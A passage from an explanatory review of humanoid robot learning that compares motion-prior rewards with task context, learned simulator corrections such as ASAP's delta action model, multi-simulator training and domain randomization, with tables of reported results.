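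Mo and colleagues train a network to score how well each recorded motion suits the current situation, such as the direction and distance of a target. When one of the policy's actions turns out better than expected, the movement at that moment counts as suitable. A second training signal keeps the scores tied to the recorded motions. The scores set how strongly each recording influences an add-on to the discriminator. By the end of training, the network gave higher scores to walking clips when the target was nearby and to fast running clips when it was distant.

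The researchers added this context to both AMP and SMP, the frozen diffusion reward. The table gives the average task return over three training runs.

| Task | AMP | AMP with context | SMP | SMP with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a location | 408 | 467 | 376 | 437 |
| Steer | 299 | 480 | 496 | 512 |
| Follow a path | 184 | 302 | 252 | 268 |
| Dodge a ball | 424 | 458 | 447 | 471 |
| Dribble a ball | 319 | 456 | 458 | 466 |

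The gains were 8 to 64 percent with AMP and 2 to 16 percent with SMP. In the test with 100 copies of each walking clip, the return with context fell only from 467 to 454.

Much of the gain may come from giving the discriminator information about the task. When the researchers kept the add-on but gave every recording equal influence, AMP scored 441 on dribbling, compared with 319 for plain AMP and 456 with the full add-on. On dodging, equal influence gave 430, hardly better than plain AMP, so the learned scores seem to matter there. The comparisons are all with priors that lack context, not with the task reward alone. Mo and colleagues also didn't measure motion quality, so the robot may have become better at the tasks while moving less naturally.

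Cheng and colleagues measured both. Their flow-matching prior for tennis receives the point where the racket should meet the ball, the direction the ball should leave in, and the time until contact. It learned from 24 minutes of strokes reconstructed from video, including mirrored copies. They trained policies in simulation with three kinds of prior, each with and without this information, and with the task reward alone:

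| Reward | Balls struck | Commanded stroke used | Landing error | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 8% | 2% | 6.2 m | 311 |
| AMP | 3% | 1% | 6.8 m | 9.0 |
| AMP with context | 59% | 34% | 0.8 m | 5.6 |
| SMP | 2% | 1% | 8.3 m | 37.7 |
| SMP with context | 80% | 38% | 0.4 m | 17.9 |
| FMP | 7% | 6% | 6.9 m | 32.3 |
| FMP with context | 81% | 48% | 0.4 m | 14.5 |

For all three priors, context improved tennis performance and brought the motion closer to the data, so this comparison shows no trade-off between the two.

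Box carrying gave a similar but weaker result. The robot set the box down at its goal in 43 percent of episodes with the task reward alone, 55 percent with a flow-matching prior and 83 percent when that prior also received the positions of the box and the goal. The 43 percent figure is unreliable because its standard deviation over three training runs was 39 percentage points. The task reward alone also gave a slightly smaller average final distance from the goal, at 0.34 metres compared with 0.38.

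### When motion data helps the robot learn the task

In the tennis experiment, the reward for hitting the ball applied only within about a tenth of a second of contact and near the right place. A robot that moves at random almost never earns it, and the task reward doesn't guide the backswing. The prior with context also rewards the preparation, which leads the policy to movements it would be unlikely to find by itself. All the policies started from the same initial states, so recorded starting poses don't explain the difference.

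Demonstrations can also hinder learning when they show a different task. *APC-RL* (Rietz, Zuidberg dos Martires and Stork, 2026) tested a method that reshapes the policy's actions around demonstrated ones, which is not a style reward but raises the same issue. In a simulated maze, the method found the goal faster than all the others tested when the demonstrations led there. When they led elsewhere, it failed to learn, even though the policy could in theory have undone the reshaping.

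Rietz and colleagues therefore added a second policy that ignores the demonstrations, along with a rule that favours whichever policy has the higher estimated return in the current state. Both policies learn from every action, so the demonstration-based policy can't dominate just because it starts out better. This combination solved the maze even faster than learning from scratch when the demonstrations were poorly matched, but it was slower than the original method when they were well matched.

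### Telling a real trade-off from a bad match

If better-matched data or information about the situation restores the lost performance, naturalness did not cause the loss. The tennis results fit this description, and so do the AMP policies that slowed down when the dataset became mostly walking. The GR1's failure on stairs with a fixed weight of 0.5 probably does too, since people climb stairs naturally and the demonstrations didn't include stair climbing. Nobody has yet repeated that experiment with recordings of people on stairs.

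Naturalness and task performance still conflict when the best solution is one that no person or animal would use. Rolling up the stairs earned more reward than walking, and recordings of people climbing stairs wouldn't change that. The same conflict can arise when an animal's gait doesn't suit the robot's body, as may have happened with Husky. In these cases a style reward reduces performance however good the recordings are, and the engineer has to decide whether natural movement is worth the loss.

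AMP with context produced tennis strokes closer to the data than the other two priors did, but its hit rate was about 20 percentage points lower. Cheng and colleagues suggest that AMP emphasizes reproducing the data over performing the task. That would be a trade-off, but the methods differ in too many ways to be sure. Training one of them at several style weights and plotting hit rate against Fréchet distance would show whether moving closer to the data lowers the hit rate.

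## What still has to be fixed in the simulator

A tracking reward leaves a policy little freedom over style. If a policy trained with one does well in simulation but badly on the real robot, the cause is probably errors in the simulated motors and contacts, poor sensing, or a reference motion that the robot can't perform, rather than unnatural movement.

### Learning a correction from the real robot

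Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, measured this kind of failure on a Unitree G1 and trained a correction for it. They reconstructed human movements from video, retargeted them to the robot, and trained tracking policies in the Isaac Gym simulator. Besides the tracking terms, the reward had nine penalties, on things such as torque, joint limits and foot slip, so even strict imitation did not replace the hand-designed terms. The correction works like this:

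1. The tracking policies run on the real robot while cameras and onboard sensors record its states. The program also stores the policies' actions.
2. The simulator puts its robot in a recorded state and applies the recorded action plus a correction.
3. A network, the "delta action model", learns by reinforcement learning to choose small corrections that make the simulated robot end up where the real one did.
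4. The researchers freeze this network, build it into the simulator, and continue training the tracking policy there with its original reward.
5. The finished policy runs on the real robot without the network.

The corrected simulator computes

next state = f(s, a + Δ(s, a))

where f is the original simulator, s the state, a the policy's action and Δ the learned correction. Suppose a simulated knee has a stiffness of 40 newton-metres per radian, but the real motor delivers only 80 percent of the torque it should. A target 0.5 radians ahead of the joint produces 20 newton-metres in simulation and 16 on the robot. The network learns to shorten that target by 0.1 radians, which brings the simulated torque down to 16. A policy that needs 20 newton-metres then has to learn to set the target 0.625 radians ahead. That target also produces 20 newton-metres on the real robot, which is why the robot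 doesn't need the network.

Gao and colleagues first tested the method using two other simulators, Isaac Sim and Genesis, in place of the real robot. The table compares it with two alternatives, adjusting the simulator's physical parameters and learning a direct change to the predicted state. The first column of results shows how far the simulated body has drifted after one second of replaying actions recorded in Isaac Sim. The other columns show the trained policies' average position error on the hardest movements.

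| Correction | Drift in replay | Policy error in Isaac Sim | Policy error in Genesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 mm | 148 mm | 175 mm |
| Adjusted parameters | 78 mm | 165 mm | 186 mm |
| Change to the predicted state | 68 mm | 137 mm | 190 mm |
| Delta action model | 38 mm | 129 mm | 129 mm |

A policy trained and tested in Isaac Gym had an error of 116 millimetres on these movements, so the delta action model closed most of the gap in Genesis. On medium-difficulty movements in Isaac Sim, the error fell only from 114 to 112 millimetres. Parameter adjustment was also a weak baseline, because the search covered only three values of each parameter, such as 95, 100 and 105 percent of the default gains.

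Fine-tuning with random noise added to the actions also reduced the error in Genesis, but by less than the learned correction did. The learned correction therefore helped partly by fixing particular errors, not only by making the policy more robust.

A correction model for all 23 joints needed more than 400 recorded clips in simulation. On the real robot, the movements overheated the motors, and two G1 robots broke during data collection. The researchers therefore corrected only the four ankle joints, using 100 clips. A mechanical linkage drives the ankles, and ordinary simulation models represent it poorly.

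After fine-tuning, the error in body position fell 18 percent on a kick, from 61 to 50 millimetres. It fell 30 percent, from 159 to 112 millimetres, on the "Silencer", a one-legged celebration by the basketball player LeBron James that was not in the correction data. The paper's conclusion reports reductions of up to 52.7 percent, much higher than either figure. The only comparison on hardware was with the policy before fine-tuning, so extra training may explain some of the gain. Still, correcting four joints seems to have removed a good part of an error that a better imitation reward could not have removed.

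### A jump that failed after the reward changed

*Contact-UAN* (Fey, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing how an imitation reward interacts with a simulator error. It also adds a learned correction to the G1's joint targets. The correction network receives only each joint's speed and distance from its target over the last 60 milliseconds, so it can learn how a motor responds but not much about the movement as a whole. Its training data was six and a half minutes of real walking, recorded with the robot's own sensors.

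Recordings with ground contact are hard to replay in a simulator. In the one Fey and colleagues used, a standing foot sinks slightly into the floor, and raising the robot by 2 millimetres halves the force on it. A network that starts from the wrong height learns to correct the height error instead of the simulated motors. The researchers therefore estimate the foot position that reproduces the real load. In a test between two simulators, this raised the share of policy runs that lasted 20 seconds without a fall from 50 to 97 percent.

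They then trained jumping policies in two stages, with and without the correction. In the first stage, the policies only had to follow a reference jump. Both worked on the real robot, but the one trained with the correction tracked the reference better and jumped higher. In the second stage, they fine-tuned both policies with a task reward for height. The policy without the correction failed on landing, while the other jumped even higher than before and landed stably, even when pushed.

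Fey and colleagues call this "consistent with" a policy exploiting errors in the motor model. The errors were present in both stages, but they caused a failure only once the reward favoured height. This suggests that the reference motion had been keeping the policy away from movements that depended on those errors. But the evidence is thin, because the paper doesn't say how many attempts were made, and higher jumps are harder to land anyway. Running the failed policy in the corrected simulator would be a useful check. If it also fell there, the motor model would be the likely cause.

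A policy can also reproduce its simulated movement on the real robot but require different forces. At commanded speeds up to 2.5 metres per second, policies with and without the correction ran at similar speeds on the real robot, but the corrected policy used 20 percent less torque. At 3 metres per second, the uncorrected policy overheated the motors within seconds. An engineer comparing only speed or appearance could easily have missed the problem.

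Researchers disagree about how well such corrections generalize to new movements. In *BeyondMimic*, Liao, Truong and colleagues (2025) criticize ASAP's corrections as specific to each motion and prone to overfitting. *TAM* (2026), which proposes a different correction for robot arms, also says that such models are usually tied to one policy, task or round of data collection. The improvement on the "Silencer" is some evidence against this, and Fey and colleagues' network, trained on walking, also helped with running and jumping. A correction limited to the motors may generalize better because the same motors drive every movement.

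Any correction to the simulator has to be trained on data from the real robot. *DynaMimic*, by Xing, Huang and colleagues (2026), trains a network to predict contact forces and then applies the equations of motion. It tracks human movements more accurately than an earlier learned model, but it learns the forces from a simulator, so it would also reproduce that simulator's errors.

### Training in several simulators at once

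In *PolySim*, Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce dependence on any one simulator without using real-robot data. They trained tracking policies on 14 movements in Isaac Gym, Isaac Sim and Genesis at the same time, then tested them in MuJoCo, which they had not used for training. A trial failed if the average body position was ever more than half a metre from the reference. In the main comparison, they did not randomize physical parameters.

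| Trained in | Success in Isaac Gym | Success in Isaac Sim | Success in MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis | 4% | 72% | 12% |
| Isaac Gym | 100% | 32% | 50% |
| Isaac Sim | 14% | 96% | 4% |
| Isaac Sim and Genesis | 40% | 100% | 10% |
| All three | 93% | 100% | 56% |

In the single-simulator rows, policies trained in Isaac Sim followed their clips almost perfectly there but failed nearly every time in MuJoCo, so strict imitation in one simulator does not guarantee success in another. Mismatched settings may explain some of these failures, but the policies clearly depended on simulator details that the reference motion does not determine.

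Lei and colleagues' headline improvement of 52.8 percent is a gain in percentage points over the weakest baseline, Isaac Sim alone. Compared with Isaac Gym alone, the gain is 6.4 points, and each training iteration takes more than twice as long. More variety did not always help, since combining Isaac Sim with Genesis led to slightly lower success in MuJoCo than using Genesis alone.

Another test favours the method, though on a single movement, the basketball player Kobe Bryant's fadeaway shot. Policies trained in Isaac Gym or Isaac Sim with ordinary domain randomization succeeded 10 percent of the time in MuJoCo, while policies trained in all three simulators without that randomization succeeded every time. Training in the simulators one after another worked poorly, apparently because the policy forgot what it had learned in the earlier ones.

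Training this way should discourage exploits that depend on one simulator's contact solver or time-stepping method, because they would earn less reward in the other two. Like testing in a second simulator, it does not reveal errors that all the simulators share. PolySim deliberately gives each simulator the same robot description, motor model and gains to keep them comparable, so any errors in these are shared. If the description leaves out the ankle linkage that troubled Gao and colleagues, every simulator leaves it out, and a test in MuJoCo with the same description would not reveal the problem.

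The paper also offers a proof that a mix of simulators has a smaller sim-to-real gap than any single one. But the proof assumes the point in doubt, that some mix is closer to reality than each simulator alone. If the real floor has a friction coefficient of 0.6 and the three simulators use 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, no mix comes closer than the 0.8 simulator. The proof also blends the simulators at every step, but in training each simulated robot runs in only one of them.

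Lei and colleagues ran policies on a real G1 and report that all of them succeeded. Those policies had also trained with parameter randomization. They give no error figures for the hardware runs and no hardware comparison with single-simulator training, so they have measured the benefit only in simulation.

### How much to randomize

Randomization within one simulator requires fewer resources, but researchers disagree about how much of it tracking policies need. Liao and colleagues randomize only a few properties. Their G1 performed cartwheels, sprints and spinning jumps after training with the same settings for every movement. They credit this limited randomization, accurate modelling, a careful choice of the policy's inputs and outputs, and fast control software. Their reward adds only three penalties to the tracking terms, for joint limits, abrupt actions and self-collision.

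Seo and colleagues reused that tracking reward but found that more randomization "stabilizes the behavior at deployment time". *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?* (Amadio and Mingo Hoffman, 2026) used a narrow selection of randomizations, and its policies also ran on a real G1 without further training. The table shows what each group varied when training policies to follow human motion.

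| System | Friction | Centre of mass | Joint offsets | Body mass | Motor gains | Delay | Pushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Yes | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Liao and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | Yes |
| Seo and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Amadio and Mingo Hoffman | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – | Yes |

The dispute is small, because Seo and colleagues add only body mass and motor gains to the list from *BeyondMimic*. Neither group reports an experiment that adds or removes these terms and counts how often the robot falls.

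The setups also differ in ways that could change how much randomization a policy needs:

- **Movements.** Seo and colleagues' demonstrations include lifting a box and pushing, which put extra load on the robot. Training with varied body mass may help with that, while a cartwheel involves no such load.
- **Learning algorithm.** Seo and colleagues used FastSAC, which reuses old experience, instead of the standard PPO. The two may produce policies with different sensitivity to errors.
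- **Control of the joints.** Liao and colleagues scale the policy's actions by each motor's torque limit, while Seo and colleagues' general recipe bounds them by the joint's range of motion. The same output can therefore request very different torques.

Liao and colleagues also set low joint stiffness, calculated from each motor's inertia, so that the legs give way a little on impact. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman compared these settings with the stiffer ones common in other systems. When the real robot crouched, average torque was the same with both, but the stiffer joints reached a peak of 75 newton-metres instead of 55, and the ankles oscillated more. Lower stiffness may therefore reduce the need for randomization.

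What to randomize also depends on the robot's task. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman trained two policies that differed only in whether random forces were applied to the hands during training, then hung weights from the real robot's right hand. At 4 kilograms, the elbow sagged by 15.5 degrees without the random forces and 6.6 degrees with them. Clips of people moving freely could not have taught the robot to hold the weight. The experiment had only one run per policy, but the two policies had tracked human motion about equally well in simulation without a load.

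Wide randomization makes policies cautious, and the chosen ranges may still not include the real robot's properties, as *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) points out. Sampling more simulators reduces the simulation optimization bias described earlier, but only for the properties that engineers vary. For example, Fey and colleagues' policies trained without the learned correction used the motor settings and the kind of randomization from *BeyondMimic*, yet they needed more torque than policies trained with the correction and no robot-specific randomization.

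Researchers have not settled on how much to randomize in the simulator. *TaskNPoint* (2026), which teaches a humanoid to hit a backhand, randomizes a narrow list of properties, close to the list used by Liao and colleagues. *HoloMotion-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a tracker trained on uneven ground, with delays of up to two control steps and centre-of-mass shifts of up to 10 centimetres. A middle course is to use real data to set the ranges. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* describes one such method, SimOpt, which adjusts the randomization until simulated runs match recorded ones.

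### The case against too much realism

In *Too Much of a Good Thing*, Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026) argue that making a simulator more realistic can hinder learning. Most of them work at Apptronik, which makes humanoid robots. They accept that a policy must train in an accurate simulator before it runs on hardware, but they object to using that simulator for all of training.

Part of their argument is that engineering time leads to what they call "simulator lock-in", where a team is limited to the research its one simulator supports. The team has to measure or tune rotor inertia, joint friction, gains and delays, and the results may not carry over to another simulator because each handles physics differently. After enough of this work, repeating it to switch simulators would take too much time.

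Their other argument is about exploration. A policy learns to walk by trying random joint targets. On a light robot, these produce a quick stutter that soon turns into steps. A heavier robot needs stiffer joints to hold itself up. If every dimension of a robot grows by a factor c, its mass grows by c³. By their estimate, the required stiffness grows with mass times length, or c⁴, while available torque grows only with motor volume, or c³. For a robot twice as tall, stiffness rises 16-fold and torque 8-fold. A random target that used a quarter of the available torque on the small robot now uses half, so exploration reaches the motors' limits much sooner. Lower stiffness would help learning but transfer badly.

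Their solution is to learn the movement in an easy simulator and the motor commands in an accurate one. For Apollo, they first trained a walking policy in Isaac Lab on a simplified robot with soft joint control and no joint friction, delay, torque limits or speed limits. They also trained a second network to predict the robot's next pose and foot contacts. They froze that network and used its predictions as the reference motion for a new policy, which they trained with an imitation reward in a carefully validated MuJoCo model. The new policy ran on the real Apollo without further training.

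The simplified simulator has ideal motors, which encourage exploits such as the robotic fish's flutter. But the next stage uses only the movement, not the actions that produced it. If a step requires more torque than the real motor can produce, the new policy can't reproduce it in the accurate model, provided that model has the correct torque limit. The imitation reward may still encourage the policy to attempt the impossible step, as it does with badly retargeted motion.

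The case study shows that early training can work without a realistic simulator, at least for walking. An accurate one is still needed later, since the transfer relied on what Morgenstein and colleagues call "extensive system identification efforts". They report no success rates on hardware and do not compare their policy with one trained in the MuJoCo model from the start, so it is unclear how much the less realistic early training helped. ASAP also starts in an imperfect simulator and corrects the physics later, which suggests the two positions are closer than the paper's title implies.

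### What a reward can and cannot correct

A reward ranks the movements that a simulator makes possible. It can remove the incentive to exploit an error that favours a strange movement, but it can't change what the simulator predicts for any movement. Errors that affect the reference motion itself, such as a badly modelled ankle, therefore have to be fixed in the simulator.

| Source of the problem | What a reward can do | What addresses the cause |
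|---|---|---|
| Motors that respond instantly | Discourage the trembling this encourages | Measured delays, or a correction learned from the robot |
| Motors that are too strong | Penalize torque, to leave a margin | Measured limits, or a learned correction |
| A missing joint linkage | Very little | A better robot model, or a learned correction |
| A quirk of one contact solver | Discourage it if the movement looks odd or the forces are unusual | A better solver, or training in several simulators |
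| Unknown floor friction | Penalize large sideways forces | Randomized friction |
| Unknown loads on the hands | Very little | Randomized hand forces |
| Drifting estimates of the robot's position | Very little | Better state estimation |

The last row comes from Liao and colleagues, who attribute the robot's occasional remaining failures to such drift, especially when it gets up from the floor. Making the movement more natural or the contact physics more accurate would not fix the drift.

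The two middle columns overlap for motors because a torque penalty can keep a policy away from the range where the motor model is wrong. Some hand-designed terms may therefore be compensating for inaccurate simulated physics, and correcting the motor model might let engineers remove them. Gao and colleagues did not test this, because they fine-tuned with the same reward, including all nine penalties. Repeating the fine-tuning without the torque penalties, in both the original and the corrected simulator, would show how far the correction can replace them.
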